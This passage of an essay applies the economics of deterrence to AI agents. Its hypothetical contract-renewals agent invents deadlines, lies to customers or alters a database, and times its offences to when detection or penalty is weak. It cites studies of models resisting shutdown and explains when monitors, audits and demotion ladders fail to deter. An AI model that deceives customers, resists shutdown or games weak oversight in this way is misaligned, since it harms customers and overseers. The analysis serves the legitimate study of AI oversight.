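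Thorstad reports that Cullen and others have trained agents to come close to this pattern in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent collects coins. Those tasks are much simpler than renewing contracts by email, and language models may not have such orderly preferences. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models a game in which they could score one, two or three points by choosing that number. Choosing three also brought a consequence, such as shutdown or a capability restriction, whose intensity the experimenters varied from zero to ten. Across six kinds of consequence, only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off.

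A shutdown-indifferent model would give up points to avoid a capability restriction but not to avoid shutdown. None of the eight models showed this pattern, and every model that responded to capability restriction to a statistically significant degree also did so to shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave up the points at even a slight threat of shutdown, but gave them up for capability restriction only at about the middle of the scale. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and the models answered with a single digit in a game that had no real consequences for them. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ten models tended to engage in more misconduct when threatened with shutdown or a changed goal than with other threats, such as losing tools or resources. They caution that they used few scenarios, and they did not test deterrence.

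### When the company wants the same outcome

The penalty can't hurt the outcome-valuing agent without also hurting the company, because both want the contracts renewed. Requiring approval leads to six fewer renewals a day. If other staff make up $m$ of these, the agent and the company both lose $6-m$ renewals a day, and the company also has to pay for the reviewers and the extra staff. If the company reassigns enough work to make up all six, neither loses any renewals, so the penalty no longer hurts the agent.

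Designers often try to make an agent's goal match its principal's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game, a model in which the machine's payoff is how well it satisfies the human's preferences. Thornley gives the example of an aligned agent that, among lives of equal length, prefers the one that leaves more money in the user's bank account. The user could cut this agent's budget, but the cut would hurt the agent only if it left the user with less money. The more closely an agent's goal matches its principal's, the harder it is to penalize the agent without also harming the principal.

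The assistance-game paper also requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about everything else. This may help the human keep control of the decision to stop the machine, but it does not help with restriction, which leaves the machine running and makes it worse at the work that both parties care about.

The threat of restriction may therefore not be credible, because the company may have no reason to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut on day four and the company catches it that evening. The 6 extra renewals stand. If the company required approval for the remaining six days, it would lose 36 renewals and would not undo the offence. If it cares only about how many contracts it renews by day ten, it does better to do nothing, and an agent that can work this out has no reason to fear the threat. The example has so far assumed that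 the company always carries out its threat, and this assumption needs a defence.

### What could make the threat credible

The agent's misconduct shows that its goals differ from the company's, since an agent that wanted exactly what the company wanted would not have invented a deadline. That difference explains why the company needs a sanction, but it may not make the sanction any less harmful to the company. The two may disagree only about dishonest renewals, and requiring approval also slows down the honest ones, which both want.

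The agent might also share the company's goal but have misjudged what would serve it, in which case the company can tell it so. Thorstad argues that when a human asks an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would end badly, and an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once he asks. A message explaining that the company objects to invented deadlines would give the renewals agent the same kind of information, without the loss of six renewals a day.

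A better defence is that the company also counts the harm done by the offence. Suppose a new opportunity for a shortcut arises one day in five, and each invented deadline harms the company as much as losing 50 renewals, net of the contracts it brings in. Before any offence, the company puts the chance that the agent would take such an opportunity at one in twenty. Requiring approval would then save the equivalent of half a renewal a day but lose six. After an offence, the company is almost sure the agent would do it again, so requiring approval would save about ten. The company now has good reason to restrict the agent even if it never threatened to, and the agent can foresee this.

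The threat is credible here because the restriction also contains the agent. It is less credible when the company has nothing further to prevent, as in the original example, where the agent has only one chance to take the shortcut. It is also less credible if the company concludes that the offence was an accident, since an accident is weak evidence of what the agent will do next.

The company could also automate the decision by programming the agent's harness to require approval through day ten whenever a check detects an invented deadline. Nobody would then have to choose, on the evening of day four, to give up 36 renewals. But the company owns the harness, so the rule commits the company only if changing it is difficult or slow, for instance because a separate security team controls the harness. The agent must also know about the rule and believe that it will stay in force. An automatic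 rule also applies to false alarms, and each one loses the company six renewals for every remaining day.

A threat to restrict the agent might be more credible from an outside body than from the company itself. For example, if the agent works through a platform that another firm runs, that firm loses little when the agent renews fewer contracts, but may lose a good deal if customers come to distrust messages sent through its service.

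Scale may also give a company a reason to carry out the threat. A company that runs fifty copies of the agent, each with its own customers, can expect 500 renewals a day. Putting one copy under approval reduces this to 494, a loss of just over one per cent. If the other forty-nine learn what happened and therefore avoid the shortcut, the company may gain more than it loses. A company with a single agent and a single deadline does not have this incentive.

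This works against copies that value outcomes only if the six renewals stay lost. If other copies have spare time and take over the customers, the company loses no renewals and the restricted copy loses nothing it values. A copy that values its own work would still lose six renewals a day while the company lost none, which makes it the easiest kind of agent to threaten credibly. However, the copies all run the same software, and an agent might count another copy's renewals as its own work. Reassigning the customers would then not penalize it.

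### A task that ends with the session

Many agents have a goal only while a session lasts. The renewals agent's goal concerns contracts renewed by day ten. If the company reads the logs on day twelve, discovers the invented deadline and requires approval for the next batch of contracts, the agent loses nothing on any of the three readings. Late detection shortens any penalty, and it removes this one entirely because the agent's goal did not include the next batch. The prospect of working through that batch slowly therefore gave the agent no reason to refuse the shortcut.

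The company may still say that it has demoted the agent, since the same model will handle the next batch with fewer permissions. That later session has a new goal, which the need for approval will hinder, and it may have no memory of the offence. The restriction can limit damage in the later session, and may deter misconduct there if the company threatens to extend the restriction after further offences. But it cannot have influenced the earlier choice if the agent that made it did not care about the later session.

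Mikaelson and colleagues suspected that the models might be avoiding shutdown and restriction only to protect their ability to score in later rounds, so they added to the prompt that this was the final round. A model that cared only about its points should then have ignored the threats and chosen three. The researchers describe the results as paradoxical and inconsistent with purely strategic behaviour. A company therefore can't assume that a real model will disregard a penalty that comes after its task, but it has no good reason to rely on such a penalty to deter the model.

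The company can give such an agent something to lose by checking messages during the session, while there are still contracts to renew. It could also give the agent a longer goal, such as renewing as many contracts as possible over a year, so that next month's permissions matter to it today. But a longer goal would also give the agent more reason to protect those permissions by means other than good behaviour, including hiding its offences.

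## When the threat of restriction deters

An agent with something to lose will still break a rule if it gains more from the offence than it expects to lose from the penalty. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

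For an agent that wants as many renewals as it can expect to get, the threat of restriction deters if

$$p\,L \ge G$$

where $p$ is the probability of detection, $L$ is the number of renewals the agent would lose through restriction, and $G$ is the number it would gain from the offence. When the two sides are equal the agent has no reason to prefer either course, and the examples below count such a tie as deterrence.

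Besides fines, Becker's list of punishments includes restrictions on a person's occupation and suspension of a driver's licence. He measures the cost of a prison sentence partly by the earnings the prisoner forgoes. The renewals an agent fails to make while it needs approval are a cost of the same kind.

### The renewals agent, day by day

Suppose the agent believes the company will carry out its threat and nobody else will renew the contracts it misses. If the company catches the shortcut on the evening of day $t$, the agent loses 6 renewals on each of the remaining $10-t$ days. The chance of detection is one half, so by taking the shortcut the agent gains 6 renewals and loses $3(10-t)$ in expectation.

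| Day of the offence | Renewals lost if caught | Expected cost | Expected cost if detection takes three more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 27 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threat deters the agent through day eight, when the agent breaks even, but not on days nine and ten. If the company needs three more days to discover the offence, the threat deters the agent only through day five. Each day of delay makes the last deterred day one day earlier, so a delay of eight days would leave the agent undeterred from the start.

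A company may therefore have to choose between a quick check and a thorough one. A check that catches every offence but takes three more days imposes an expected penalty of $6(7-t)$. On day one this is 36, compared with 27 for the quick check. The two penalties are equal on day four, and from day five the quick check deters more, although it misses half of all offences.

The company is also less able than a legislature to make up for weak detection with a harsher penalty. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average result, a state can save money by catching fewer of them and raising the fine. The company cannot keep making a restriction harsher in this way, because the agent can lose no more than it would have achieved in the time left. To deter the shortcut on day $t$ by requiring approval, the company must detect it with a probability of at least $1/(10-t)$. That is one in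 nine on day one, one in five on day five and certainty on day nine, and on day ten no probability is high enough.

Requiring approval on days nine and ten whatever the agent has done would block the shortcut on those days, but it would also remove two of the free days that the agent stood to lose. The agent would then face no penalty for an offence on day eight and would lose only 3 renewals for one on day seven, so the threat would deter it only through day six. If the company extended the blanket rule to days seven and eight, the threat would fail on days five and six. If it kept extending the rule to cover the days on which the threat failed, it would end up requiring approval from the first morning, which would contain the agent but leave no deterrence.

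Hiding the deadline would work better, if the task allows it. Suppose each day ends with a nine-in-ten chance of another day's work. The agent can then always expect nine more days, so it can expect to lose 27 renewals if it takes the shortcut. But an agent that doesn't know its deadline can't plan for it, and most tasks of this kind need some planning.

All of this assumes that the agent cares about its average result. An agent that counts the task as a success only if it reaches 103 renewals will take the shortcut on any day, because honest work brings only 100 and the shortcut gives it at least an even chance of success. Becker calls people who like a gamble "risk preferrers" and shows that they respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. For this agent, severity makes no difference, and even a detection rate of nine in ten would leave it better off cheating. If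 a company sets an agent a target that it cannot reach honestly, the threat of restriction will no longer deter the agent from cheating.

### Good conduct for the sake of later offences

A pension gives human employees a reason to behave on their last day of work, because they collect it afterwards. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, start from a similar proposal by Becker and George Stigler, in which officials earn a wage premium or a pension that they lose if caught cheating. They point out that the same reasoning applies to any future income, including income from theft, so an official who expects to steal a great deal next year has a strong reason not to get caught this year.

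The same is true of the renewals agent if it can take the shortcut every day and a reviewer would block the shortcut. On day ten it takes the shortcut, since no penalty can follow, so it makes 16 renewals that day if it is still free and 4 if it is under approval. An agent caught on day nine now loses 12 renewals, up from 6. The expected loss is half of that, 6, so day nine becomes a break-even day too. On day eight the expected loss rises from 6 to 9.

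Niehaus and Sukhtankar found this effect among Indian officials who ran a public employment scheme. The officials stole by reporting days of work that nobody had done. In 2007 the state of Orissa raised the scheme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, which made each invented day worth more. Some projects paid by the piece at rates that did not change, so the officials running them had no more to steal than before. But many of these officials had daily-wage projects coming up. Theft on the piece-rate projects fell, in absolute terms and compared with neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. By a rough calculation, total theft rose 64% less than it would have after a temporary wage increase. Some of the underlying estimates are imprecise, and Niehaus and Sukhtankar advise caution about the size of the effect.

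The most likely penalty in Orissa was suspension or transfer to a less desirable job, so the case resembles demotion more closely than most research on crime does. The officials also made at least 150 times their wages from theft, which shows how much of an official's motive can be illicit.

This reason for good conduct disappears when the company closes off the later offence. Suppose the company blocks the shortcut on day ten without slowing the agent's other work. The agent would again lose only 6 renewals if caught on day nine, or 3 in expectation, so it takes the shortcut then, a day earlier than it otherwise would have. Niehaus and Sukhtankar expect the same shift whenever a crackdown reduces what officials hope to steal later, because keeping the job is then worth less to them.

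The agent's record is also misleading, because nine days without an offence look the same whether the agent is honest or is behaving well only to keep its chance to take a shortcut on day ten. If the company responds to the clean record by giving the agent more customers or access to payments, that shortcut becomes more valuable.

### Why heavier penalties belong to graver offences

Suppose that on day five the agent could also do something worse, such as telling customers that the law obliges them to renew, which would bring 20 extra renewals. If the company punishes every offence by requiring approval, either offence loses the agent an expected 15 renewals. The agent therefore doesn't invent the deadline, which would bring only 6 extra renewals, but it does tell the larger lie.

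The company can deter both offences by reserving full suspension, with no replacement agent, for the more serious one. If suspended for the last five days, the agent loses 50 renewals, or 25 in expectation, which is more than 20. It still loses 15 for the invented deadline.

Suspension for both offences would also deter both here, so the example does not explain why the lighter penalty should stay light. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a 1970 essay (Stigler, 1974), explains why. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Stigler calls the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence, and a uniform penalty provides none, however heavy.

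This matters when the temptation is too strong for any penalty the company has. If the lesser offence were worth 26 renewals to the agent and the greater 30, suspension for either would leave it 1 renewal ahead with the lesser and 5 ahead with the greater, so it would choose the greater. If the penalty for the lesser offence were reduced to approval, the agent would be 11 ahead with the lesser and still 5 ahead with the greater, so it would choose the lesser. The company can't prevent an offence in either case, but it can make the agent prefer the lesser one by reducing the penalty for it.

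Stigler's argument applies to the number of offences as well as their gravity. Suppose the agent could invent several deadlines on day five, each worth 6 renewals, and one evening check would find either all of them or none. Three would bring 18 renewals for the same expected loss of 15, so an agent that would decline to invent one deadline would invent three. The company does better if each message has its own one-half chance of detection. Stigler gives the probability of at least one detection in $n$ offences as $1-(1-p)^n$, which for three is 7/8, so the expected loss rises to just over 26. But the penalty cannot exceed 30 renewals, and five invented deadlines would bring 30 for an expected loss of 29. The company therefore needs a penalty that grows with the number of offences to deter the fifth.

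The order of the penalties also depends on the kind of agent. A shutdown-indifferent agent would commit the more serious offence, because it loses nothing by being suspended. The company would have to keep it running and restrict it further, for example by requiring approval and cutting its budget so that it can renew only one contract a day. The agent would then lose 9 renewals a day, or an expected total of 22.5 for an offence on day five, which is enough to deter an offence worth 20.

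### When checking is also a choice

So far the probability of detection has been fixed. In practice, a company has to pay someone to read the messages, and it may stop if they rarely find anything. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, George Tsebelis (1990) therefore treats crime as a game in which offenders and police respond to each other.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this inspection game to two AI models. A solver produces an answer, which may be aligned (what the principal wants) or misaligned, and an auditor decides whether to check it.

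| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver is aligned | Solver: $r_A$. Auditor: $-r_{fp}-r_{audit}$ | Solver: $r_A$. Auditor: 0 |
| Solver is misaligned | Solver: $r_M+\Omega$. Auditor: $r_{catch}-r_{audit}$ | Solver: $r_A+\Omega$. Auditor: 0 |

The solver normally receives a reward of $r_A$, which falls to $r_M$ if the auditor catches it. It gains $\Omega$ from misalignment whether or not it is caught. The auditor loses $r_{audit}$ on every check, gains $r_{catch}$ for a catch, and loses a further $r_{fp}$ if it challenges a good answer.

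No pair of fixed choices is stable as long as catches are worth the cost of checking and the penalty exceeds the gain. If the solver always behaves, checking is a waste and the auditor stops. Once the auditor stops, the solver does better by misbehaving, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium both sides mix their choices, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

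$$p_{align}^*=\frac{r_{catch}-r_{audit}}{r_{catch}+r_{fp}},\qquad p_{audit}^*=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}$$

On day five, the renewals agent loses 30 renewals if it is restricted and gains 6 by taking the shortcut. If checks catch every offence, the equilibrium rate of checking is 6/30, or one day in five. Suppose the reviewer earns 10 points for a catch, loses 1 for each check and loses another 2 after a false alarm. The agent then complies 9/12 of the time, or three days in four. If the company replaces restriction with suspension, the penalty rises to 50 renewals and the rate of checking falls to 12%. The agent still complies three days in four, because its equilibrium rate of compliance depends only on the reviewer's payoffs. Increasing the reviewer's reward for a catch to 22 points would raise compliance to seven days in eight.

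In this game, a heavier penalty reduces checking but does not improve behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that this result is new. Economists call it the paradox of penalties, and there are good reasons not to take it literally. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced offending by more than predicted.

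Players who learn by trial and error may never settle at the equilibrium. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In a finite population, chance eventually leads everyone in each group to behave the same way. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when they were in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty did not matter. A company with a handful of reviewers and thousands of agents is closest to this last case.

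The paradox also depends on the auditor being free to stop auditing. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) distinguishes an inspector who commits to an audit rate that everyone can see from one who does not. With a committed rate, Becker's threshold applies and a heavier penalty deters more. The day-by-day table therefore holds if the company programs its harness to check a fixed share of messages and nobody can lower that share during a quiet month, but otherwise the inspection game applies.

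An agent that cannot see the detection rate acts on its own estimate. If the company catches half of all offences but the agent believes it catches one in ten, the agent expects to lose 3 renewals by taking the shortcut on day five. It takes the shortcut and half the time ends up under approval, so the restriction contains the agent but does not deter it.

### What the solver and the auditor learned

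Agarwal and colleagues used penalties as training signals, which change a model's weights, like the penalty that reduced collusion among the pricing programs. They say they are not describing a model that consciously reasons about rewards. The renewals agent, however, is supposed to foresee a restriction and choose accordingly, with its weights unchanged. Their experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a threat would influence the agent.

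Both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. The solver wrote a Python program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined to challenge the program. A separate controller switched among eight sets of rewards during training, favouring those that had recently led to good results for the principal.

With the controller, wrong programs fell from 62% of the solver's responses to 29% on held-out tasks. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor, the share stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 programming-contest problems, the solver trained with the controller gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained with a simple fixed reward. But it solved fewer problems because it declined far more of them. Most of its refusals were sensible, as it failed on 86% of the held-out tasks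 that it would have declined but the researchers forced it to attempt.

These results come from a single training run of each kind. The controller also kept changing both players' rewards, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty on the rate of auditing.

One of the runs with fixed rewards comes closest to matching the theory. Midway through training, the auditor was declining to challenge 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved, which left the auditor too little reason to keep checking. This is doubtful, because about 60% of that solver's responses on held-out tasks were still wrong. The reward table suggests a simpler cause. Declining never carried a penalty, while the auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that wrote poor tests would have learned to decline even if every program had been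 wrong. Either way, the run suggests that reviewers whom a company pays by results may stop checking.

### Restricting an agent that did nothing wrong

A check that sometimes wrongly flags an honest agent weakens the threat. Stigler argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Agarwal and colleagues include an unreliable judge in one version of their model, where they multiply the penalty by the probability that the judge flags a bad answer minus the probability that it flags a good one. If the two probabilities are equal, the agent has nothing to gain by behaving.

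Suppose the renewals agent faces some chance of a false alarm on each honest day, and that a false alarm, like a real offence, means it needs approval through day ten. The agent still has one opportunity to take the shortcut, and a one-half chance of being restricted if it does.

| Chance of a false alarm on an honest day | Expected cost of the shortcut on day five | Last day on which the threat holds |
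|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | Day eight |
| 1 in 10 | 9.8 | Day seven |
| 2 in 10 | 6.1 | Day five |
| 3 in 10 | 3.3 | No day |

False alarms weaken the threat in two ways. With a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10, taking the shortcut raises the agent's chance of restriction that day by only 3 in 10, because it might have been restricted anyway. The freedom the agent risks is also worth less, since a false alarm may take it away later in the week. When the false-alarm rate reaches 3 in 10, the threat no longer deters the agent on any day, even though the check still flags offences much more often than honest work.

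Accidents also weaken deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues allow for a solver that aims at one kind of answer and produces the other. If that happens one time in ten in each direction, the deterrent effect of the penalty falls by a fifth. An agent that sometimes misquotes a price by mistake can be penalized even when it tries to be accurate, so the penalty gives it less reason to try.

Even an accurate reviewer may not deter dishonesty if a bad filter chooses which messages it reads. Suppose a reviewer condemns 80% of the dishonest messages it reads and 30% of the honest ones, but an automatic filter passes on only a fifth of dishonest messages and three fifths of honest ones. This could happen if the filter looks for the word "deadline" and dishonest messages rarely contain it. The reviewer then condemns 16% of all dishonest messages and 18% of all honest ones, so an agent is less likely to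 be condemned if it cheats.

False alarms can also deter honest work. Suppose that a message about a real deadline would bring the agent 3 extra renewals on day one, but has a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken for an invented one. Restriction from day one would lose the agent 54 renewals, so the expected loss from sending the message is 5.4, more than the 3 it would gain, and the agent leaves it out. The company loses three honest renewals without learning why. A learning system can take this caution very far. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a tenth of a point for declining a task, it declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks.

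Restricting an innocent agent after a false alarm also leaves the company with less to threaten it with. Suppose the agent could alter contracts directly in the company's database on day five, gaining 12 renewals without sending a message that a reviewer could refuse. An unrestricted agent would lose an expected 25 renewals if suspended, so it would leave the database alone. An agent already under approval makes only 4 renewals a day and would lose only 10 if suspended, so it would gain by altering the contracts.

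## Ladders of permission and closer supervision as a penalty

An agent that already works under approval has less to lose than one that doesn't, but it may also be easier to catch. If the company detects half of all offences, the threat of suspension is too weak on day five to keep such an agent from altering contracts in the database, because the agent would gain the equivalent of 12 renewals and expect to lose only 10. If closer supervision raises the detection rate to three in five, the expected loss rises to 12 renewals, which is just enough to deter the agent. A budget cut that slowed the agent to 4 renewals a day would reduce its renewals as much as approval does, but the detection rate would stay at one half.

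The supervision has to cover the offence, of course. A reviewer who reads every message will not notice a change in the database.

Requiring approval both slows an agent and makes misconduct easier to detect, but a company can impose either effect alone. It can review the agent's messages after they are sent, without slowing it, or cap the number sent per hour without having anyone read them. An honest agent loses nothing from closer monitoring alone. Monitoring penalizes only an agent that wants to offend again, so the threat of it has limited deterrent effect.

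### Two groups of firms

Economists worked out the effects of such a penalty for firms that pollute. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, reports that the Connecticut authorities knew of 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221. Yet firms seemed to comply most of the time, even though compliance cost them much more than they could expect to pay in fines. This may be partly because the records overstated compliance. Heyes also cites a 1979 estimate that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

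Winston Harrington's 1988 model shows how weak enforcement could still produce a good deal of compliance. The regulator divides firms into a trusted group, which it seldom inspects and fines lightly, and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines heavily. Firms change groups only after an inspection. A trusted firm found in violation moves to the target group, and a target firm found in compliance has some chance of moving back.

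Cason and Gangadharan, in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with a chance of inspection in each period of $p_1=0.2$ in the trusted group and $p_2=0.5$ in the target group, and fines of $F_1=50$ and $F_2=300$. After a clean inspection in the target group, the regulator releases the firm with probability $u$, which is 0.9 in some versions and 0.1 in others. The firm counts each period $\beta=0.9$ times as much as the one before.

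A firm has four strategies: comply in both groups, violate in both, violate only while trusted, or violate only in the target group. Violating only in the target group is never the best strategy, because a firm that gains by violating under heavy penalties gains even more under light ones.

Suppose that compliance costs $c=200$ a period. In the target group the expected fine for a violation is $0.5\times300=150$, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. To see why it may comply, let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the total future cost, starting in the trusted and the target group, for a firm that violates only while trusted:

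$$E_1=p_1F_1+\beta\big[(1-p_1)E_1+p_1E_2\big]$$

$$E_2=c+\beta\big[p_2u\,E_1+(1-p_2u)E_2\big]$$

With $u=0.9$, the solution is about 599 for the trusted group and 877 for the target group, so being back in the trusted group next period is worth about 277, or 250 after discounting. Complying costs a firm in the target group 50 more than the expected fine, but the firm complies because doing so gives it a 45% chance of release (an inspection half the time, followed by release nine times in ten), which is worth about 112. Economists call this additional incentive "leverage".

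More generally, compliance in the target group pays as long as

$$c\le p_2F_2+\frac{\beta p_2u\,(p_2F_2-p_1F_1)}{1-\beta(1-p_1)}$$

which comes to $150+225u$ with these numbers. The firm will bear a compliance cost of up to 352.5 if release is likely ($u=0.9$), but only 172.5 if it is unlikely ($u=0.1$).

Once released from the target group, the same firm violates again. The expected fine in the trusted group is only 10, and the threat of a transfer adds no further deterrence. At worst, a transferred firm has to comply for a while, and a firm that complied to avoid the transfer would already bear that cost. With $u=0.9$, the firm spends 69% of its time in the trusted group and violates throughout that time.

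Approval works differently, because even an honest agent loses 6 renewals a day to the delay. The renewals agent therefore has a reason to avoid its first offence, whereas Harrington's firm has no reason to behave until the regulator has caught it. A company that only samples more of a known offender's messages is acting more like Harrington's regulator, and should expect good conduct while the extra sampling lasts.

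### How sharply people responded

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students at Purdue University play the role of the firm. Each student made 61 choices over seven series of periods, with different compliance costs and chances of release, and earned more money by keeping costs down. The model predicts that trusted players will break the rules in every period except those with the lowest compliance cost.

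| Compliance cost | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Predicted in the target group | Violations in the target group | Violations in the trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | Comply | 15% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.1 | Comply | 22% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.9 | Comply | 18% | 83% |
| 200 | 0.1 | Violate | 49% | 86% |
| 200 | 0.9 | Comply | 37% | 89% |
| 375 | 0.1 | Violate | 81% | 90% |
| 375 | 0.9 | Violate | 64% | 93% |

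The two rows for a cost of 200 test leverage most directly. According to the model, players in the target group should always violate when the chance of release is lower and always comply when it is higher. The violation rate fell only from 49% to 37%, or from 47% to 29% in the last three series, when the players had more practice. At a cost of 375, even a nine-in-ten chance of release should not be enough to make compliance worthwhile, but the higher chance still reduced violations from 81% to 64%.

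Cason and Gangadharan attribute the pattern to mistakes, which players made less often when a mistake cost them more. Players chose the more profitable course more often, but not always, and their risk aversion explained none of the difference. A company that sets its penalties barely high enough to make offending unprofitable should therefore still expect a fair number of offences.

The experiment used students and small sums, but Cason and Gangadharan also cite two studies of real firms. Helland found that American pulp and paper mills were inspected more often for one or two quarters after a violation, much as in the model. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites slightly reduced later violations.

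Harrington's scheme increases scrutiny only of what an offender does after being caught. In a tax audit experiment by Alm and others, people cheated until an audit caught them, then reported honestly for the two periods in which another audit was certain. Compliance was higher when an audit instead led the authorities to examine earlier returns. Environmental inspectors can seldom do this, because they cannot go back and measure past emissions. A company with complete logs can reread everything its agent has sent, so when it finds one invented deadline, it can search for others. Each undetected offence therefore remains a risk to the agent, provided that the company still has something to take away when it finds the offence.

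### Transfers at random

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, looked for the rules for moving firms between groups that achieve a given rate of compliance with the fewest inspections. In the best scheme with two groups, the regulator moves trusted firms into the target group at random and inspects only firms in that group. A firm leaves the target group as soon as an inspection finds it in compliance. Inspecting trusted firms is wasteful because they violate in any case. Firms in the target group comply for the prospect of a long stay outside it, and the regulator can set the length of that stay through the random draw.

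In the experiment's scheme with a compliance cost of 200 and a good chance of release, a firm that follows the best strategy complies 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it in 29 periods out of 100. Under Friesen's rules, the regulator could get the same compliance with about 9 inspections in 100 periods, by moving a trusted firm into the target group with a probability of about 13% and inspecting that group 30% of the time. This comparison overstates the advantage of Friesen's rules, because Cason and Gangadharan did not choose the version of Harrington's rules that needs the fewest inspections. In an experiment by Clark and others, which they cite, Friesen's rules needed only slightly fewer inspections.

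The saving requires giving up the link between offence and penalty. An honest firm goes into the target group as often as a dishonest one, and if the target group meant approval for every message, an honest agent would lose 6 renewals for every day it spent there. Friesen's rules also do not enforce compliance outside the target group. They cannot achieve high rates of compliance when compliance is expensive, and Friesen notes that targeting has no advantage for a regulator that wants full compliance. Neither scheme suits a company that could not survive one serious offence by a trusted agent.

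### Five levels of authority

A ladder of permissions has more than two groups, which differ in what the agent may do and how closely it is supervised. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, designs one for personal AI agents that keep the same mailbox, memory and tasks over months. The last column below applies it to the renewals agent. It assumes that writing to existing customers counts as sending, and that a person sends the agent's drafts when the agent isn't allowed to.

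| Level | What the agent may do | What it needs | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | Draft documents and messages | One review period with verified results | 4 |
| 2 | Send messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents | 10 |
| 3 | Run code, change its workspace, call paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and a budget reserve | 10 |
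| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete | The principal's approval of each action | 10 |

At level 4 the agent has its widest powers and its closest supervision, so the approval requirement there is a condition of having those powers rather than a penalty.

Reputation is a running average of review scores. After each review, the new reputation is $(1-\eta)$ times the old one plus $\eta$ times the latest score, where $\eta$ sets how quickly older scores lose weight. The score depends on verified success, speed, cost and audits, and Su wants the auditor to choose at random what to check, so the agent cannot predict it. An agent needs a minimum number of good reviews to be promoted, and is demoted automatically after a verified incident or a lasting fall in reputation.

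Su insists that the permission be set in the software that controls the tools, because the agent could ignore an instruction in the prompt. The agent also receives a short record of its level, budget and next review, so it can take the threat of demotion into account.

Only two of the four steps down affect the renewals agent. It loses 6 renewals a day when it falls from level 2 to level 1, and the other 4 when it falls to level 0. An agent that cleans data by running code would be unable to do any of its job once it fell from level 3 to level 2. A ladder with a single order of levels therefore punishes different agents very differently for the same offence, as one would expect from Tarsney's proof about rankings of power.

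A single ladder also matches penalties to offences badly. If an agent at level 3 sends a misleading message, the company can block further messages only by moving the agent to level 1, which also stops it from running code. A separate ladder for each kind of permission would let the company withdraw the one that the agent misused and leave the rest. *Deliberative Curation* comes closer to this, with its rate limits and suspended privileges. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal register of AI agents, with machine-readable terms that software would apply to each act. It calls revocation a "legal kill switch", but such terms could in principle also remove one power for a small breach and most powers for a grave one.

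### What the simulation measured

Su tested the ladder in a simulation, as part of a system that also chooses the model, computing effort and level of checking for each task. The main runs used 20 random seeds with 3,000 tasks each. Su measured the return on resources, which is the value of completed tasks divided by the cost of the computing, delay and checking that went into them.

The full system had a return of 16.67. When Su replaced the ladder with a fixed level 2, the return fell to 8.66, and verified success fell from 81% of tasks to 66%. In a separate test with 600 tasks for each of the 20 seeds, the agent's average authority fell from 3.64 to 1, and the return fell by 74.6% from 15.73.

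These effects are large, but they follow from how the simulator treats authority. An agent cannot complete a task that requires a higher level than it has. An agent at level 1 therefore fails at many tasks regardless of effort, and the return falls because less work gets done. The numbers measure how much authority contributes to output, and so how much a principal, or an agent that values the same output, would lose from a demotion, but not whether the prospect of demotion makes an agent behave.

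Another of Su's tests comes closer to testing discipline through demotion. The simulated agent puts in more effort if it values its future in the job, and having more authority makes that future more valuable. Removing this concern for the future changed the return only from 16.67 to 16.66. Su calls this a boundary case because the bonuses and checks in these runs already made effort worthwhile without this concern. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the runs provide no evidence that the prospect of demotion disciplines an agent.

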